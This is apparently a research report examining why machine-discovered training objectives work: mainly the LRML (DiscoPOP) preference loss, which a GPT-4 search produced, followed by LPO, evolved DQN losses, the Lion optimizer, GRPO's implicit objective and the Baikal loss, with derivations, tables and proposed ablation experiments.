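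No published study appears to have done this. Reliably distinguishing an accuracy of 64% from guessing would take about 100 separate pairs (own calculation). The roughly 100 losses in the 2024 search could supply only half that many if each were used once. CIFAR-10 would be a practical place to start, because researchers can train a small image classifier many times with the compute needed for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model.

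## The log-ratio modulated loss: what its analysis shows

Lu and colleagues analysed the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML, or DiscoPOP) more closely than any other discovered loss after the search. The published log comes from a different run and doesn't include GPT-4's rationale for this loss, so in this section we test the researchers' explanations. The calculations are ours unless we credit a source.

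### The formula and its shape

With the names shortened, the code is:

```
w = sigmoid(rho)
loss = (1 - w) * logistic(beta * rho) + w * exp(-beta * rho)
```

As a formula, with σ for the sigmoid function:

LRML = (1 − σ(ρ)) × log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(ρ) × exp(−βρ)

When ρ is clearly negative, *w* is close to 0 and only the logistic part remains. When ρ is clearly positive, *w* is close to 1 and only the exponential part remains. (The paper prints the formula in four places, two of them with a sign error, so the code is the safer reference.)

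The loss switches between its two parts very quickly. The weight *w* rises from 0.12 at ρ = −2 to 0.88 at ρ = 2, while βρ only moves from −0.1 to 0.1, so the two component losses hardly change. Near zero, the logistic loss is about 0.69 and the exponential loss is about 1, so shifting weight from the logistic to the exponential loss raises the total and creates a bump in the curve. The table shows this bump at β = 0.05, with slopes taken with respect to βρ. A negative slope means that training raises ρ.

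| ρ | DPO loss | LRML | DPO slope | LRML slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 1.313 | 1.313 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| −5 | 0.826 | 0.829 | −0.56 | −0.51 |
| −2.37 | 0.754 | 0.786 (local minimum) | −0.53 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 | −0.50 | +0.78 |
| 1.44 | 0.658 | 0.878 (local maximum) | −0.48 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.576 | 0.777 | −0.44 | −0.75 |
| 20 | 0.313 | 0.368 | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| 40 | 0.127 | 0.135 | −0.12 | −0.14 |

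The slope at ρ = 0 is +0.78, the sum of two parts. If *w* stayed at 0.5, the slope would be half of the logistic loss's −0.5 plus half of the exponential loss's −1, or −0.75. But *w* changes too. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero and one unit of βρ is 20 units of ρ, so *w* grows at a rate of 5 per unit of βρ. This shifts weight from the logistic loss, which is 0.693 at ρ = 0, to the exponential loss, which is 1, and adds 5 × 0.307, or 1.53, to the slope.

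For clearly positive ρ, LRML has the slope of the exponential loss, −exp(−βρ). DPO's slope is −exp(−βρ)/(1 + exp(−βρ)), so LRML's gradient is 1 + exp(−βρ) times as large, or about 1.4 times at ρ = 20 and 1.1 times at ρ = 40. For clearly negative ρ, the two losses have the same gradient.

The bump, the property Lu and colleagues found most surprising, exists because GPT-4 applied the sigmoid to ρ instead of βρ. With `sigmoid(beta * rho)`, the slope at zero would be −0.67 and the loss would fall steadily. Lu and colleagues regard the missing β as a coding mistake and list LRML among the five losses that mishandle β. For their experiments with other values of β, they replaced ρ inside the sigmoid with βρ/0.05, which changes nothing at β = 0.05 and keeps the bump.

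### The first steps of training

Every pair starts at ρ = 0, where the loss rises as ρ increases. At the first update, LRML's gradient is therefore DPO's multiplied by −1.57. AdamW largely cancels the difference in size, so the first step is about as large as DPO's but goes in the opposite direction, towards the rejected answers.

This phase probably doesn't last long. A pair with ρ above 1.44 gets a strong push upwards, and a pair below −2.37 gets DPO's push upwards. As the model changes, the pairs spread out and more of them leave the bump between these values. If the values of ρ follow a bell curve around zero and the pairs otherwise affect the weights equally, the average push is towards the preferred answers again once the standard deviation of ρ exceeds about 3. On a 200-token answer, a ρ of 3 is only 0.015 per token.

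But even a short phase could matter in this setup, because training lasts only about 110 updates (two passes over about 7,000 pairs, at 128 pairs per update). Logging the average ρ over the first 20 updates would show how far the model moves the wrong way.

### The exponential term, the curriculum and randomness

Lu and colleagues write that the exponential term dominates when ρ is large and that this "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". The exponential term does have most of the weight there, but this matters little because log(1 + exp(−βρ)) and exp(−βρ) are almost equal for large βρ. At ρ = 40 they are 0.127 and 0.135. LRML also doesn't emphasize larger differences more, because its slope flattens from −0.75 at ρ = 5 to −0.14 at ρ = 40. Its slope is steeper than DPO's by the largest margin just past the bump.

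They also say that the logistic loss handles moderate differences well when ρ is negative. This may be true, but DPO uses the same loss for those values, so that loss cannot explain a gain over DPO.

The bump makes the loss non-convex, so its curve does not bend upwards everywhere and training can get stuck in a dip that is not the lowest point. Lu and colleagues suggest that the bump and the reversed gradient at ρ = 0 might help by adding randomness or by introducing a curriculum, a planned change in what the model learns as training goes on. They did not test either idea.

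The curriculum idea at least has some basis in the formula. The function receives no count of training steps, but all the pairs start on the bump and few are on it later, so the bump mainly affects early training. Researchers could test this by training one model with DPO for the first 20 updates and LRML afterwards, and another in the reverse order. If the benefit comes from the early phase, only the model that starts with LRML should show it.

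The formula contains no random element, but it could amplify existing randomness, because small chance differences determine which pairs get past 1.44 first, and those pairs then get the strongest push. It is hard to tell from the formula alone whether that would help or harm the model.

### The noisy-label hypothesis

Lu and colleagues' most developed explanation is that the dip at ρ = −2.37 might catch pairs with noisy or incorrect labels. This is reasonable because mislabelled pairs are a known weakness of DPO. *PLC-DPO* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that estimates whether each label is correct, reversed or a tie, and points out that standard DPO turns a reversed pair directly into a gradient on the model. If such pairs stayed in the dip, the model would stop learning from them.

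To test the hypothesis, Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write more positive film reviews, using pairs of reviews from the IMDb dataset. The dataset includes a score for each review from a separate sentiment classifier, so they could measure how far apart the two reviews in a pair were. Of the training pairs, 1.35% lay between the local minimum and the local maximum. The average gap between the two scores was 0.98 for these pairs and 3.9 for the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that the pairs between the two points are probably the hardest to tell apart and that this supports the hypothesis.

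However, the table with these results is internally inconsistent. The first two columns of numbers below are as printed, and the last column swaps the averages of the last two groups.

| Position of the pair | Share of pairs | Average gap, as printed | Average gap, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −2.37 and 1.44 | 1.35% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Below −2.37 | 6.22% | 4.086 | 1.141 |
| Above 1.44 | 92.43% | 1.141 | 4.086 |
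| Weighted average of the three groups | 100% | 1.322 | 3.861 |

Lu and colleagues report an overall average of 3.861, which matches only the last column. The confidence intervals also fit. The average of 4.086 must belong to the group with most of the pairs, because its interval of ±0.045 is almost as narrow as the ±0.043 for the full dataset.

The pairs below −2.37, which the model ranks clearly against their labels, are almost as ambiguous as the pairs on the bump (an average gap of 1.14 compared with 0.98), and there are more than four times as many of them. LRML behaves like DPO on these pairs. If all pairs below 1.44 count as ambiguous, only about a sixth of them are on the bump, and the loss treats most of the others as DPO would.

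A small gap also doesn't show that a label is wrong. Lu and colleagues compared the absolute size of the gap and not its sign, which would show whether the classifier agrees with the label. If the dip catches mislabelled pairs, the classifier should often give the higher score to the review labelled as worse.

The choice of range is another problem. Pairs caught in the dip should gather on both sides of −2.37, but the range begins at exactly −2.37, so it includes only one side of the dip. It also includes pairs near the top of the bump, where the loss doesn't keep them. The table also labels the limits as values of βρ, although they match the curve only as values of ρ at β = 0.05. If the researchers sorted the pairs by βρ, they counted pairs over a range 20 times as wide as the bump.

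Most importantly, the analysis has no control. Whatever the loss, a trained model will often have a ρ near zero on a pair of similar reviews, because a change that makes one review more likely tends to do the same for the other. The same count under DPO might therefore also find a small share of ambiguous pairs in that range. The public DPO chat model allows a rough estimate. Its average ρ is about 32, and 72% of its evaluation pairs have a positive ρ. A bell curve fitted to those two figures would put about 2.3% of the pairs between −2.37 and 1.44. That is more than LRML's 1.35%, even though DPO's loss has no bump that could trap them. The tasks and models are different, so this estimate can't replace a control, but it shows that the 1.35% alone is not evidence of a trap.

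The control would take little work. Lu and colleagues have published their code, including a script that trains and evaluates the IMDb models, and one run takes about 30 minutes on four GPUs.

### Results on tests outside the search

Explaining LRML's gain over DPO also requires evidence that the gain is real. LRML led DPO by only 0.028 points in the search, well within the noise of the search score. Tests that the search did not use provide better evidence. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. In the TL;DR task, separately trained models summarized Reddit posts, and the judge compared their summaries with ones that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, with standard errors.

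| Loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
| AQFL | 13.63 ± 1.05 | 15.55 ± 0.71 | 85.03 ± 1.22 |
| LRML | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| DPO, public model | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| DPO, researchers' model | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| AQL | 11.11 ± 0.96 | 13.63 ± 0.68 | 81.87 ± 1.32 |
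| DBAQL | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| Hinge | 10.67 ± 0.94 | 13.16 ± 0.69 | 83.02 ± 1.29 |
| CELL | 10.27 ± 0.93 | 12.26 ± 0.61 | 86.33 ± 1.14 |
| PFL | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

(AQFL is the "Adaptive Quantile Feedback Loss", CELL is the equal mix of exponential and logistic losses, and PFL is the "Policy Focused Loss".)

All seven discovered losses beat DPO in the search, but only three beat the researchers' DPO model on AlpacaEval. This is what one would expect if luck had raised many of the search scores.

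LRML leads the researchers' DPO model by 1.98 points, about 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent. With the correction for length, the lead is 1.97 points, or about 2.1 standard errors. But on that measure LRML is only 0.05 points ahead of the public DPO model, which scores 1.92 points higher than the researchers' DPO model even though both were trained with the same loss. Lu and colleagues also compared the models with the starting model. After the correction for length, LRML won 65.2% of these comparisons, the researchers' DPO model 63.3% and the public DPO model 59.9%. Here too, LRML's lead over the better DPO model (1.9 points) is smaller than the difference between the two DPO models (3.4 points).

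The researchers picked LRML from several candidates partly because of its results on these tests, so selection again gave it an advantage.

On summaries, DPO did slightly better than LRML, but the difference is well within the error. PADLL won the most comparisons, but its win rate fell to 76.1% after a correction for length, compared with 82.8% for DPO and 81.9% for LRML.

LRML looked somewhat better on the IMDb task. At β values of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, its models wrote more positive reviews than the DPO models while staying closer to their starting point. Lu and colleagues averaged the results over ten sets of generated reviews, which reduces the noise from generating text but does not show how much the results would change if they retrained the models.

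The paper also reports how often each chat model gave a positive ρ to held-out evaluation pairs. LRML did worst of the four losses plotted, behind DPO, the hinge loss and PADLL. The bump could explain this, since it pushes pairs with ρ slightly above zero back below zero. If training with LRML does produce better answers, it does so without teaching the model to rank the preferences more accurately.

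### Failures at extreme values of β

Lu and colleagues report that LRML has trouble converging on IMDb when β is 0.01 or lower, or 2.5 or higher. They think the likely cause is that the search used only β = 0.05. The formula allows a more specific explanation of each failure.

At β = 0.01, the model kept writing mostly negative reviews. The researchers suspect that training got stuck in the dip, and the calculation supports this. In the corrected loss, the curve keeps its shape as a function of βρ, so lowering β by a factor of five makes the bump five times as wide in ρ, and it then runs from about −11.9 to 7.2. To escape, a pair has to gain 7.2 in ρ against the slope, up from 1.44. The spread between pairs needed to end the wrong-way phase rises from about 3 to about 15.

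The direction of the failure also fits a model stuck in the dip. Training starts by pushing the model towards the rejected reviews, which are the more negative ones in this task, and a model that never left the dip would keep preferring them. This is the best published evidence that the bump can affect training, but it shows only that the bump can do harm, and it comes from a value of β that nobody used in the search.

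At β = 2.5 and 5, the loss rose sharply, and the model then collapsed and returned NaN, the marker for an undefined number. Lu and colleagues suggest that a large gradient on the bump may be responsible and that gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, might help. But the slope on the bump never exceeds 0.82, which is less than the magnitude of nearly 1 that DPO's slope reaches on badly misordered pairs.

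An arithmetic overflow seems at least as likely. The code calculates exp(−βρ) for every pair, including those where *w* is practically zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this overflows to infinity once ρ falls below about −89/β. Multiplying infinity by a *w* of zero then gives NaN.

| β | ρ at which the overflow occurs |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about −1,770 |
| 1 | about −89 |
| 2.5 | about −35 |
| 5 | about −18 |

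One pair with ρ that far below zero would be enough. It would also explain the spike, because the loss of such a pair is about 89 just before the overflow. Clipping would then help only if it kept ρ from falling that far. Logging the lowest ρ in each batch would test this, as would rewriting the code to skip the exponential where its weight is zero.

### A rival account

Another possible explanation for the AlpacaEval results does not involve the bump. It may help to give pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order less weight relative to correctly ranked ones. Some of the wrongly ranked pairs have wrong labels, and in others the two answers are about equally good, so weighting them heavily would teach the model little. GPT-4 proposed PADLL for roughly this reason.

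The comparison below divides each loss's gradient at βρ = −1 by its gradient at βρ = 1.

| Loss | Gradient on the wrongly ordered pair, relative to the other | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PADLL | 1.4 | 14.07 |
| LRML | 2.0 | 13.21 |
| DPO | 2.7 | 11.23 |
| CELL | 5.4 | 10.27 |

The win rate falls steadily as the relative weight rises. LRML and CELL are especially useful to compare because both combine the same two losses. CELL applies the exponential loss to all pairs, including those far below zero, where the loss's gradient grows without limit. LRML applies it only to pairs above zero. CELL did not do well, which suggests that the exponential loss is not valuable in itself.

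PFL, which has the lowest win rate, also seems to fit. It doubles the loss on pairs where the model gives the rejected answer the higher probability and halves it on the rest. It also uses a different loss for each group, and combined with the weighting, this means the first group starts with eight times the gradient of the second. But PFL's low win rate could be due solely to its code leaving out β, which amounts to setting it to 1 and makes the loss flatten out after very small changes to the model.

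This account also fits the corrected IMDb table better than the noisy-label hypothesis does. Most of the ambiguous pairs were below the dip, where the relative weight has an effect but the bump has none.

Still, we fitted this account after seeing the results. A random property would put the four losses in this order once in 24 tries, and one could calculate many such properties. AQFL, which came second on AlpacaEval, fits the account badly. Its weights depend on the other pair in the batch. When one pair has ρ = 40 and the other has ρ = −40, AQFL gives the wrongly ordered pair about 13 times the gradient of the other, compared with about 7 times under DPO. In the search, CELL scored above DPO and LRML, although those differences were small enough to be noise. PADLL and LRML also have no advantage on the summaries.

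The difference between LRML and DPO is modest. At βρ = ±2, LRML gives the wrongly ordered pair 6.5 times the gradient of the correctly ordered pair, while DPO gives it 7.4 times. The rival account is therefore a hypothesis that needs its own test, as do the explanations it would replace.

### Later work on the loss

Later publications mention LRML, but none appears to repeat the comparison with DPO over several training runs or to remove the bump. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that tunes a loss on simulated robots and then transfers it to language models. It notes that Lu and colleagues optimized their loss directly on the final task, and suggests combining the two approaches because they are complementary.

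Some theoretical results on preference losses don't apply to LRML because of the bump. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) would be especially relevant to the noisy-label hypothesis, but its analysis covers the hinge loss and losses with a negative slope at zero, where LRML's slope is +0.78. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) studies how preference training can make preferred answers less likely. It assumes that, near the starting point, the loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whereas LRML rises.

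The loss is still easy to use through Hugging Face's TRL training library. The library's documentation lists it as "discopop" and says that it outperformed other losses on IMDb, Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval. The claim about summaries is wrong, since DPO won slightly more comparisons. The entry also doesn't mention that training can fail at some values of β.

### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

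A small change to the code would separate the bump from the relative weights. PyTorch, the software library the researchers used, has a command called `detach` that makes training treat a value as a constant. With `w = sigmoid(rho).detach()`, training can no longer lower the loss by changing the blend. The slope at ρ = 0 becomes −0.75, no pair is pushed in the wrong direction, and the gradients away from zero stay the same.

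The opposite variant would add a bump to DPO without changing its other gradients, for example with the loss log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + 0.307 × σ(ρ). The table lists these two tests with others that address the remaining explanations.

| Experiment | Result that would support the bump | Result that would support the rival account |
|---|---|---|
| LRML with `detach` | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
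| DPO with an added bump | It beats DPO | It does not beat DPO |
| DPO with weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 on wrongly ordered pairs | The weight makes no difference | Performance falls as the weight rises |
| LRML and DPO after swapping the answers in 20% of the pairs | Under LRML, swapped pairs gather near ρ = −2.37 | LRML and PADLL lose less than DPO, and the swapped pairs do not gather there |

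Both mechanisms might contribute, in which case the version with `detach` would keep only part of the gain. Researchers would also have to tune the learning rate for each version, since the changes affect the size of the updates.

Ten runs each of DPO, LRML, LRML with `detach` and DPO with an added bump would take 20 hours on the eight GPUs that the researchers used for the chat models, less than half as long as the search took. On MT-Bench, ten runs per loss would still be too few to detect a lead as small as LRML's. The IMDb task may be a better start, because a classifier provides the reward and researchers would know exactly which pairs were swapped. If LRML does not beat DPO over repeated runs on IMDb or AlpacaEval, there may be no gain for these accounts to explain.

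## How other discovered objectives came to be explained

Other discovered objectives have stronger results than LRML. Most came from searches that changed formulas at random and kept whatever scored well, so no person or model gave a reason for them in advance. Researchers had to work out afterwards why these objectives performed well, and their attempts show how much can be explained without a stated rationale.

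### Reading a formula off a neural network

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), two years before the GPT-4 search, Lu, Kuba and colleagues looked for a better version of PPO. PPO clips the ratio *r* between an action's new and old probabilities. They replaced the clipping with a penalty that a small neural network calculated from *r* and the action's advantage *A*. An evolutionary method made random changes to the network, trained agents with each version, and moved the network towards the versions whose agents earned the most reward. It ran for 672 generations on a single simulated robot task.

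The resulting algorithm, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), also beat PPO on most tasks it had not seen during the search. But nobody can read a rule directly from the weights of a network with 128 hidden units. Lu and colleagues therefore plotted the slope of the objective for many values of *r* and *A*, and found two features that PPO lacks:

- **Rollback:** when training has already made a bad action much less likely, LPO pushes its probability back up.
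- **Cautious optimism:** when training has made a good action more likely, LPO keeps pushing, but with less and less force. It almost stops for the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors.

They wrote both features as a formula. The objective for each action is *rA* minus this penalty:

*A* ≥ 0: max(0, (*r* − 1)*A* − 2 tanh((*r* − 1)*A*/2))

*A* < 0: max(0, *A* log *r* − 0.6 tanh(*A* log *r*/0.6))

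The tanh function rises almost linearly near zero and then levels off at 1. The table compares the slopes with those of PPO with clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 (own calculation). A positive slope makes the action more likely.

| Advantage | Ratio *r* | PPO slope | Slope of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.54 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 |
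| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The word "cautious" could mislead, because the formula keeps pushing good actions well past the point where PPO stops. The researchers also describe LPO as holding bad actions near PPO's lower limit, but in the formula, rollback (the reversal of the push) begins only when the ratio falls to 0.56 for an advantage of −1, or 0.76 for an advantage of −3.

The researchers then trained agents with the formula alone. Over ten random seeds per task, it matched LPO and beat PPO on the simulated robots, using settings that others had tuned for PPO. This is strong evidence that the formula captures what made the network useful. The researchers also used this kind of test to discard a third feature, the sharp spikes in LPO's slope near *r* = 1. Adding the spikes to the formula brought no improvement, so they probably came from the structure of the network.

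The test doesn't separate the effects of rollback and cautious optimism, because the formula always contains both. Each has its own line in the formula, so researchers could replace one line at a time with PPO's rule and retrain. Lu and colleagues suggest that the two features help by keeping the agent's choices varied, and they measured higher variety than under PPO on one task. To test how much this variety helps, they would have to give PPO the same variety by other means.

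The formula satisfies the conditions of mirror learning, a theory that guarantees steady improvement under idealized assumptions. PPO satisfies them too, as *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) points out, so the guarantee cannot explain why one algorithm outperforms the other.

(The researchers abbreviate their formula's name to DPO as well, but it has nothing to do with direct preference optimization.)

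### Evolved losses that lower value estimates

Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn to estimate *Q*, the total future reward an agent can expect after taking an action. Their loss is δ², where δ = *Q* − *Y*. The target *Y* is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by an older copy of the network. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found that DQN substantially overestimates values in some Atari games and proposed double DQN as a remedy.

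Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, started from the DQN loss and let random mutations change it. After three days on 300 processors, the search had evaluated about 20,000 programs. One of the best losses, DQNReg, has only one extra term:

δ² + 0.1*Q*

The researchers explain that this term keeps the value estimates low. They checked this by comparing the estimates with the true values of an optimal policy on several tasks. DQN often overestimated the true values, while DQNReg's estimates stayed well below them throughout training.

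Their appendix also lists search scores, summed over four training tasks, for losses of the form δ² + *kQ*, which amounts to an ablation.

| *k* | Search score |
|---|---|
| 0 (DQN) | 2.28 |
| 0.1 | 3.90 to 3.91 |
| 0.2 | 3.91 |
| 1 | 2.80 |

Without the extra term, the loss is DQN itself and the whole gain disappears. Too large a *k* also does harm. Four programs with *k* = 0.1 differ by only 0.005, although they all come from the top of the ranking, and equivalent programs with lower scores may exist. So the term clearly matters. Whether it matters because it prevents overestimation is less certain, because the formula has another reading:

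δ² + 0.1*Q* = (*Q* − (*Y* − 0.05))² + terms that don't depend on the weights in training

DQNReg is therefore exactly DQN with 0.05 subtracted from every reward (own calculation), which is why its estimates never converge to the true values. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty of 0.05 per step adds up to 5 over a very long run.

A constant penalty can also improve exploration. A new network's estimates usually start near zero, and the penalty soon pushes the estimates for actions the agent has tried without success below that, so untried actions look better. This would help most on tasks with a single reward at the end, and DQNReg solved some such tasks on which DQN and double DQN earned no reward. Double DQN also keeps estimates low early in training, so low estimates alone probably don't explain the result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting the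 network's estimates far below zero, which would remove the advantage of untried actions but keep the penalty.

Another evolved loss, DQNClipped, switches between rules:

max(*Q*, δ² + *Y*) + max(*Q* − *Y*, γ(best next value)²)

Here γ is the discount factor. Co-Reyes and colleagues say that the loss pushes *Q* down directly when *Q* becomes too large. This happens only when δ > δ², which requires *Q* to exceed its target by less than 1. If *Q* is 2 too high, the first part of the loss is the ordinary δ². The description is therefore only partly right, although the rule does bias estimates downwards.

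The researchers also logged how often each rule applied. After a small early dip, the ordinary DQN rule applied about 95% of the time. The rule that lowers *Q* was most active near the start, when overestimation is worst. Few analyses of discovered losses include such a record, which directly tests whether a mechanism operates.

The researchers repeated a similar search ten times. Four runs reached the top score, two with DQNReg and two with losses they found harder to interpret. A search that selects only for performance may therefore return a loss that is hard to explain, even when an equally good one with a short formula exists.

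### Lion and the limit on its weights

Lion is an optimizer (a rule that turns gradients into weight updates) rather than a loss, but its history is useful here because several groups have tried to explain it. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it at Google by starting with AdamW and mutating programs built from 45 mathematical functions (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). The search took about 3,000 TPU-days.

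The winning program was messy. Software removed the lines that had no effect on the output, which typically made up 70% of a program late in a search. The researchers then deleted two further functions, an arcsine and a clipping step, after finding no loss of quality without them. They also recognized that three lines together only took the sign of a number. What remained was short:

1. Average the current gradient with a running average of past gradients, in proportions of 0.1 and 0.9.
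2. Take the sign of the result, so that every weight gets an update of +1 or −1.
3. Add λ times the weight itself (weight decay), multiply by the learning rate, and subtract this from the weight.
4. Update the running average, keeping 99% of the old value.

Simplifying a program can slightly change the algorithm. The constants in the discovered program imply that the running average keeps 99.7% of its old value at each step. Rounding this to 99% shortens the average's memory to about a third of its original length (own calculation).

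Chen and colleagues suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which regularizes the model and helps it generalize. Some evidence supports this. An image model trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW, but its accuracy on new images was 2 points higher. With strong data augmentation, another form of regularization, this gain shrank to 0.65 points. On a huge text dataset, where overfitting is less of a concern, models trained with Lion predicted text no better than those trained with the baseline optimizer.

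But their ablation shows that taking the sign is not enough on its own. They tested two simpler optimizers that also take the sign but use one average instead of two. With augmentation, the image model reached 79.5% and 79.9% with these, compared with 80.1% with AdamW and 80.8% with Lion. Lion's gain over AdamW therefore depends on using two averages, which the noise account does not explain.

Eight months after the discovery, Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in size. The sign term is never larger than 1, so once a weight exceeds 1/λ, the decay term is larger and the weight shrinks. It was harder to prove that Lion also reaches a good solution within this limit. To do so, they constructed a Lyapunov function, a quantity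 that never increases as training proceeds.

The derivation shows what problem Lion solves, but not why Lion does better than AdamW. In some runs the limit could not have mattered. For their 7.5-billion-parameter language model, the Google researchers set λ to 0.01, which allows weights of up to 100. At a learning rate of 0.0001, roughly 100,000 training steps could have moved a weight by at most 10 (own calculation). *Convergence Rate Analysis of LION* (2024) proves more generally that if λ is small enough for the length of training, no weight reaches the limit and Lion solves the ordinary unconstrained problem.

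For one of the image models, λ was 10, so the limit was 0.1. Weights could approach that limit within a few thousand steps, so the constraint may well matter there. But AdamW has a similar limit, because its update is also about 1 in size when the gradient is steady. AdamW's λ in that comparison was 1, so its limit was near 1. A fair test would give both optimizers the same limit.

*Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) describes applying decay to a weight only when decay and the update point in the same direction, which removes the term representing the constraint from the Lyapunov function. Comparing Lion trained this way with Lion trained using standard weight decay would show how much the constraint contributes.

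*Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) extends the theory to Muon, an optimizer that people designed for weight matrices, and derives a limit on how far each matrix can stretch a vector. *LionMuon* (2026) uses the same approach to analyse an optimizer that alternates between Lion and Muon. An explanation that also covers cases outside the original search is much less likely to have been made up to fit one result.

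Being able to read a program is sometimes confused with knowing why it works. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion "interpretable", which is true of its code, but the code was just as readable during the eight months before anyone knew what problem Lion solved. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search also found sign-based updates, which is further evidence that they work. The paper sensibly presents its reasons for the other settings only as possibilities.

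### What GRPO's advantage maximizes

People designed GRPO, but its objective had no full derivation for about 20 months after its publication in February 2024. Davis and Recht (2025) gave one for rewards of 0 and 1 in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Their work is a good example of explaining an objective by derivation, because a reader can check every step.

Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the model's weights. Each sampled answer contributes its advantage times ∇ log(probability of the answer).

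1. Suppose the advantage is simply the reward. A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself. Adding this up over all correct answers gives ∇*p*, so the average update raises the success probability.
2. Subtracting the mean reward doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all answers always sum to 1, so ∇ log(probability) averages to zero.
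3. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for such rewards, turns the average update into ∇*p*/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).
4. The function whose derivative is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) is 2 arcsin √*p*. By the chain rule, the average update is therefore the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p*.

GRPO thus maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the success probability, averaged over prompts. Designers usually justify advantages like GRPO's as reducing noise in the updates. The derivation shows that dividing by the standard deviation also changes the training objective.

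Step 3 uses the true standard deviation, but real training estimates it from a small group. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for groups of any size. The table shows how strongly the update weights ∇*p* for prompts of different difficulty, calculated for this report from that formula without the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator. The last column is for a method that trains only on correct answers and maximizes log *p*.

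| Success probability | Plain reward | GRPO, ideal | GRPO, groups of eight | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 100 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 3.02 | 2.26 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 3.02 | 2.26 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.05 | 2.61 | 1.01 |

GRPO gives extra weight both to prompts that the model almost always solves and to those it almost never solves, a symmetry missing from the diagnosis of AV-GRPO. But the effect is small with groups of eight. A prompt with a 1% success rate gets only 1.4 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate, compared with 5 times in the ideal case.

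The derivation also predicts that if developers divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation, the model should maximize roughly log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of success. Davis and Recht give a recipe for finding the advantages that match any other smooth function of *p*.

Their result conflicts with a common description of these methods. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, say that algorithms from REINFORCE to GRPO all optimize the same expected reward. This is accurate if the model can learn to solve every prompt, because all these functions are highest at *p* = 1. It can be wrong when the model must trade success on one prompt for success on another. Suppose one change to the model raises a hard prompt's success probability from 0.01 to 0.05, and another raises a medium prompt's from 0.50 to 0.55. The second change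 adds more expected reward (0.05 compared with 0.04), but the first raises the ideal GRPO objective more (0.25 compared with 0.10, own calculation).

None of this shows that the arcsine is a good choice. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain *p*, and expect the best one to vary by task. They explain what GRPO optimizes but leave open whether optimizing the arcsine improves its scores. Researchers could test this by training with and without the division, adjusting the learning rate so that the updates have the same average size.

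### The Baikal loss

Some explanations appeal to regularization, as in the case of Lion's sign. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen evolved the Baikal loss for image classifiers in 2019. For each class, let *x* be 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and let *y* be the predicted probability. The loss is the average over all classes of

*x*/*y* − log *y*

The usual cross-entropy loss is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 1. Baikal also contains −log *y* for every wrong class, so it rises steeply if any of those probabilities approaches zero. With *n* classes, Baikal is lowest when the correct class has a probability of 1/√*n*, which is 0.71 for two classes and 0.32 for ten (own calculation). Gonzalez and Miikkulainen explain that the loss keeps the classifier from becoming too confident, which reduces overfitting.

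The formula supports the claim about confidence. Testing the claim about overfitting requires comparing Baikal with ordinary label smoothing that has the same target, which for ten classes is 0.32 for the correct class and 0.076 for each of the others. If both losses do equally well, the target explains the gain. If Baikal still does better, its steep rise at either end must also contribute.

### Objectives found by language models since 2025

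Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025), in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, produced a loss for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. A standard extra loss keeps the router from overusing some experts. ShinkaEvolve kept that loss and added a term of this form for each layer:

*c* × (1.5 − *H*/*H*max) × sum over experts of max(0, τ − *f*)

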